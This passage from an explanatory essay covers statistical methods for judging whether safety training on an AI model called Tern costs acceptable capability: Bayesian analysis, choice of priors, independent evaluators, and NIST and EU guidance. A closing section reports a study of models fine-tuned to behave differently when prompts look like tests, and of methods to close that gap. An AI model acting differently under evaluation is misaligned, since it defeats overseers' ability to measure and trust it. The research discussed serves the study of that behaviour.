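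A developer can preregister a test and still choose easy questions or train on them, so it would be better for someone else to hold the questions. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced an evaluation program that uses datasets hidden from model developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Tern's developer could also pay an outside evaluator a fixed fee, whatever the verdict. An evaluator that hopes for repeat business still has some reason to please its client, so publishing every answer would still help.

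### The coding result in Bayesian terms

An inconclusive result doesn't help much in deciding whether to release Tern. A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the loss is below the margin, using the data and a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst considered plausible beforehand.

For agentic coding, 262 tasks were lost, 211 were gained and 1,874 were unchanged. With a uniform prior over the shares of these three outcomes, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 263, 212 and 1,875, each count plus one. The true difference, the share gained minus the share lost, has a posterior mean of −2.2 points and a standard deviation of 0.93 points, so there is about an 81% probability that the loss is below three points and a 2% probability that it exceeds four.

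The two analyses agree closely because, with a flat prior and a large sample, the posterior probability of an acceptable loss is about one minus the non-inferiority p value, which was 0.19. If the developer required a 95% probability to pass, it would reach nearly the same verdicts as with the non-inferiority test. But the probability is easier to use. A manager who can withdraw the new version within a day might release it at 81%, while one whose customers install it permanently might wait for more evidence.

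The developer can also use earlier evidence in a Bayesian analysis. Suppose its previous safety-training runs lowered coding scores by one point on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With a normal prior based on those figures, the probability of an acceptable loss rises to about 93%. For a sceptic who expected a loss of three points, with the same standard deviation, the probability would be 78%.

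The developer could also favor itself through its choice of prior. A prior centered on no loss with a standard deviation of half a point would put the probability above 99.9%, even though the observed loss is more than four prior standard deviations from zero. The developer should therefore preregister the prior and also report the result under a more pessimistic one.

A regulator who wants to limit how often bad models pass would need the stricter thresholds for Bayesian methods too. Suppose a developer used a flat prior, looked five times and stopped when the posterior probability that the loss was within the margin reached 95%. A model with a loss exactly at the margin would pass about 13% of the time. Early looks are sometimes said to be harmless under Bayesian methods because the posterior probability means the same thing whenever the developer stops, provided the prior is reasonable,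 but that doesn't limit how often such a model passes.

### What official and research documents ask for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary guidance released in January 2026, covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyze and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft released for comment in November 2026, covers uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people carry out tasks.

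NIST's February report deals most directly with the statistics of Tern's plan. The agency's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (a model's performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (its performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Tern's developer makes claims about generalized accuracy, so its standard errors include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. NIST wants evaluators to say which accuracy they mean and to disclose their assumptions.

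*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which predict the chance of a correct answer from the model's ability and the question's difficulty. In NIST's tests of 22 language models, they often gave narrower intervals than a simple average, though they require more assumptions. The gain would probably be smaller for Tern, because a paired comparison already removes most of the variation in difficulty. The estimated effect would also be in log-odds, so the developer would have to convert it to percentage points to compare it with the margin.

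Much of Tern's plan matches the international network's guidance, which calls for a power analysis where possible, several attempts per question and intervals for the results. Tern's developer instead uses one attempt per question, which takes less compute when questions are plentiful. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for deciding whether a loss is small enough.

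*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission in July 2025, is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns severe risks, such as help with weapons, and doesn't require companies to show that a safeguard preserves ordinary usefulness. Evaluations under the code must be internally valid, relevant outside the test and reproducible. Its examples of how to show internal validity include large enough samples, measures of statistical power and blinding of human raters.

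The code is stricter than Tern's plan about who does the testing. Companies that sign it agree, with some exceptions, to have severe risks assessed by qualified outside evaluators who don't depend on them financially or operationally. One exception is for a model similar to one already judged safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible error. This is a non-inferiority claim in the opposite direction, because the concern is a gain in capability. The code sets no number for "negligible", so a company should declare a margin and check that the upper end of its interval for the increase in score is below it.

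Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Acceptance Cards*, propose a standard for claims that a change to fine-tuning makes a model safer. They study models that fine-tuning has made behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, and methods meant to shrink that gap. Such a method must pass four checks:

- The reduction in the gap is statistically reliable.
- It also appears on questions from new subjects.
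- The change in the model's weights matches the claimed explanation.
- The method works on a second task.

Konrad and colleagues audited 46 combinations of method and setting, and none passed all four. The closest reduced the gap by 5.2 points on new subjects, less than the 7.4 needed to pass, and lowered accuracy in ordinary use by 11.9 points. They require researchers to report the accuracy loss but set no limit on it, although they say users may add one.

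Tern's plan could supply that limit. For the closest method, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy ran from a loss of 22.5 points to a loss of 2.1. It was that wide because the 960 answers came from only 48 questions. With a margin of three points, the result would be inconclusive. A developer that wants to claim both a gain in safety and an acceptable loss of capability should therefore choose a sample large enough for each claim.
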